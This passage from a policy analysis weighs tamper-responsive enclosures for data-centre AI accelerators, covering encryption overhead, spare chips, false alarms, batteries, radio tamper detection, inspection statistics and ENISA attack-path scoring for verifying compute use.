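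Data cables need encryption wherever they leave the enclosure. An enclosure around each chip would leave the fast links between accelerators exposed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, compared with 0.5 per cent for its slower connection to the rest of the server. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. This makes a smaller enclosure more practical, though encryption doesn't prevent an owner from sending the accelerator unauthorised work.

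### Repairs

Technicians normally replace parts that fail, but each time they open the enclosure, the owner has a chance to disguise tampering as maintenance. If one accelerator in twenty failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one failure in the first year.

Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators and leaving failed ones in place. With this failure rate, a rack would have to start with about 88 accelerators to have an average of 72 left after four years, an increase of roughly 23 per cent. If only one accelerator in a hundred failed each year, 75 would be enough, an increase of about 4 per cent. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent tolerable in normal circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation requires it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. Spares work less well in some networks,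 such as Google's, where accelerators connect in a grid and one failure complicates the routes between the rest.

### False alarms and batteries

A key-generating cover has to produce exactly the same key every time, even though its capacitance changes with temperature and the measurements contain noise. Error-correcting codes fix small differences. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma, because a cover that tolerates more environmental change may also tolerate more damage. If a code could correct any 10 wrong values out of 200, an attacker who altered only 10 could leave the key intact. Accelerators make this trade-off harder, because their heat output can swing from low to more than a kilowatt as jobs start and stop.

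The size of the enclosure determines how many accelerators a false alarm disables. If one enclosure in a thousand had a false alarm each year, an owner of 10,000 individually enclosed accelerators would lose ten a year. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 instead, the average loss would be the same, but about once every seven years a false alarm would destroy a whole rack of accelerators worth 4.3 million euros.

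Tamper-responsive enclosures also need a battery, so that an attacker can't disable the sensors by unplugging them. Over five years without outside power, sensors drawing one milliwatt would use 44 watt-hours, about what five AA-sized lithium cells hold, while sensors drawing ten microwatts would use less than half a watt-hour. Attackers can target the battery too, and ENISA warns that cutting off an external one can be very easy, although the device may erase its memory first. Covers that generate keys protect stored secrets without a battery.

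### What researchers have tested

Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or tested it against physical attacks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites Happel's 2026 proposal for tamper-proof accelerator enclosures, but there seems to be no published test of a sealed enclosure around a working data-centre accelerator.

The closest experiment used radio waves to monitor a whole server. A transmitter fills the case with a signal that reflects off everything inside, so a receiver can detect when an object enters or moves. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) tested this in an empty aluminium box and in a working Dell server. The server's lid had 636 ventilation holes, 170 of them suitable for inserting a needle. The holes were 2.5 millimetres wide, far smaller than the signal's wavelengths of 3 to 14 centimetres, so they hardly affected the shielding. The researchers varied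 the processors' workload to produce rapid temperature changes.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) added a panel that changes how the radio signal reflects. Tuning the panel made detection more sensitive and more robust, including against moving fans. The method suits accelerators because it can tolerate openings for air. However, Petrie and Aarne note that the original tests used only metal probes, and that the Dell server gave off far less heat than a rack of accelerators.

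### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Against states, Ansari would settle for evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines records of nuclear material with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. For accelerators, a chip registry could serve as the records, and power monitoring could replace environmental sampling.

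Inspection works well against large-scale cheating. If an owner had opened 1,000 of 10,000 enclosures, inspectors who checked 29 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Even if a seal showed the tampering only half the time, 59 checks would be enough. But if the owner had opened only ten enclosures, inspectors with perfect seals would have to check about a quarter of the 10,000 for the same chance.

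Inspectors also have to arrive in time. An owner who opened the enclosures just after a quarterly inspection could complete a two-month training run before the next inspection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent signal that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate when a signal stops. This shortens the delay, but the owner or the state could still refuse to let inspectors in. Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects. He adds that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation that could reveal them at a border.

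The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats access control, guards and inspection as prerequisites and doesn't rely on seals or PUFs as the only defence. Under its proposal, inspectors would check that devices are correctly installed and wired, but wouldn't inspect the silicon in depth. This limited scope is probably realistic, since O'Gara and colleagues warn that there are limits to how thorough on-site inspections can be.

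Evidence of tampering can therefore reasonably be used to check what a cooperative or secretive owner has done, but not to enforce a licence against an owner who has expelled the inspectors.

### One claim for the box and the chip

Enclosing the board would help against the voltage attacks that the chip package doesn't stop, because an owner would have to get through the enclosure's mesh before reaching the supply rails. As with smartcards, ENISA has laboratories rate the whole attack path once instead of adding a score for each step. That path might require experts in two fields to devise but only one expert to repeat.

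| Attack path | Smartcard table | Box table |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault on an exposed board | 18 | 21 |
| Mesh, then a wire on the board | 27 | 31 |
| Mesh, then a voltage fault | 29 | 34 |

The box raises the voltage attack's score by 11 points on the smartcard table and 13 on the box table. That is a real improvement, but two barriers that score 27 and 18 separately don't score 45 together. The combined path falls two points short of High on one table and one point short on the other.

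The enclosure adds no protection against attacks that never cross it. Rowhammer still scores 13 on the smartcard table when error correction is off, and an owner may be able to misuse software controls for voltage or clock speed. The accelerator and its enclosure should therefore be one target of evaluation, with a single claim about the computation an owner can perform without permission.

ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements* already expects laboratories that evaluate security boxes to read microcontroller source code and write their own penetration-testing software. These laboratories would need chip specialists for the rest of the work, and the certification body would have to decide in advance which table applied.

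The certificate would also have to state who controls the site. With a difficult window for exploitation, the combined attack would score 39 on the box table, and the product would be rated High. If the owner sent the guards and inspectors away, the score would return to 34 and the same product would be rated Moderate.
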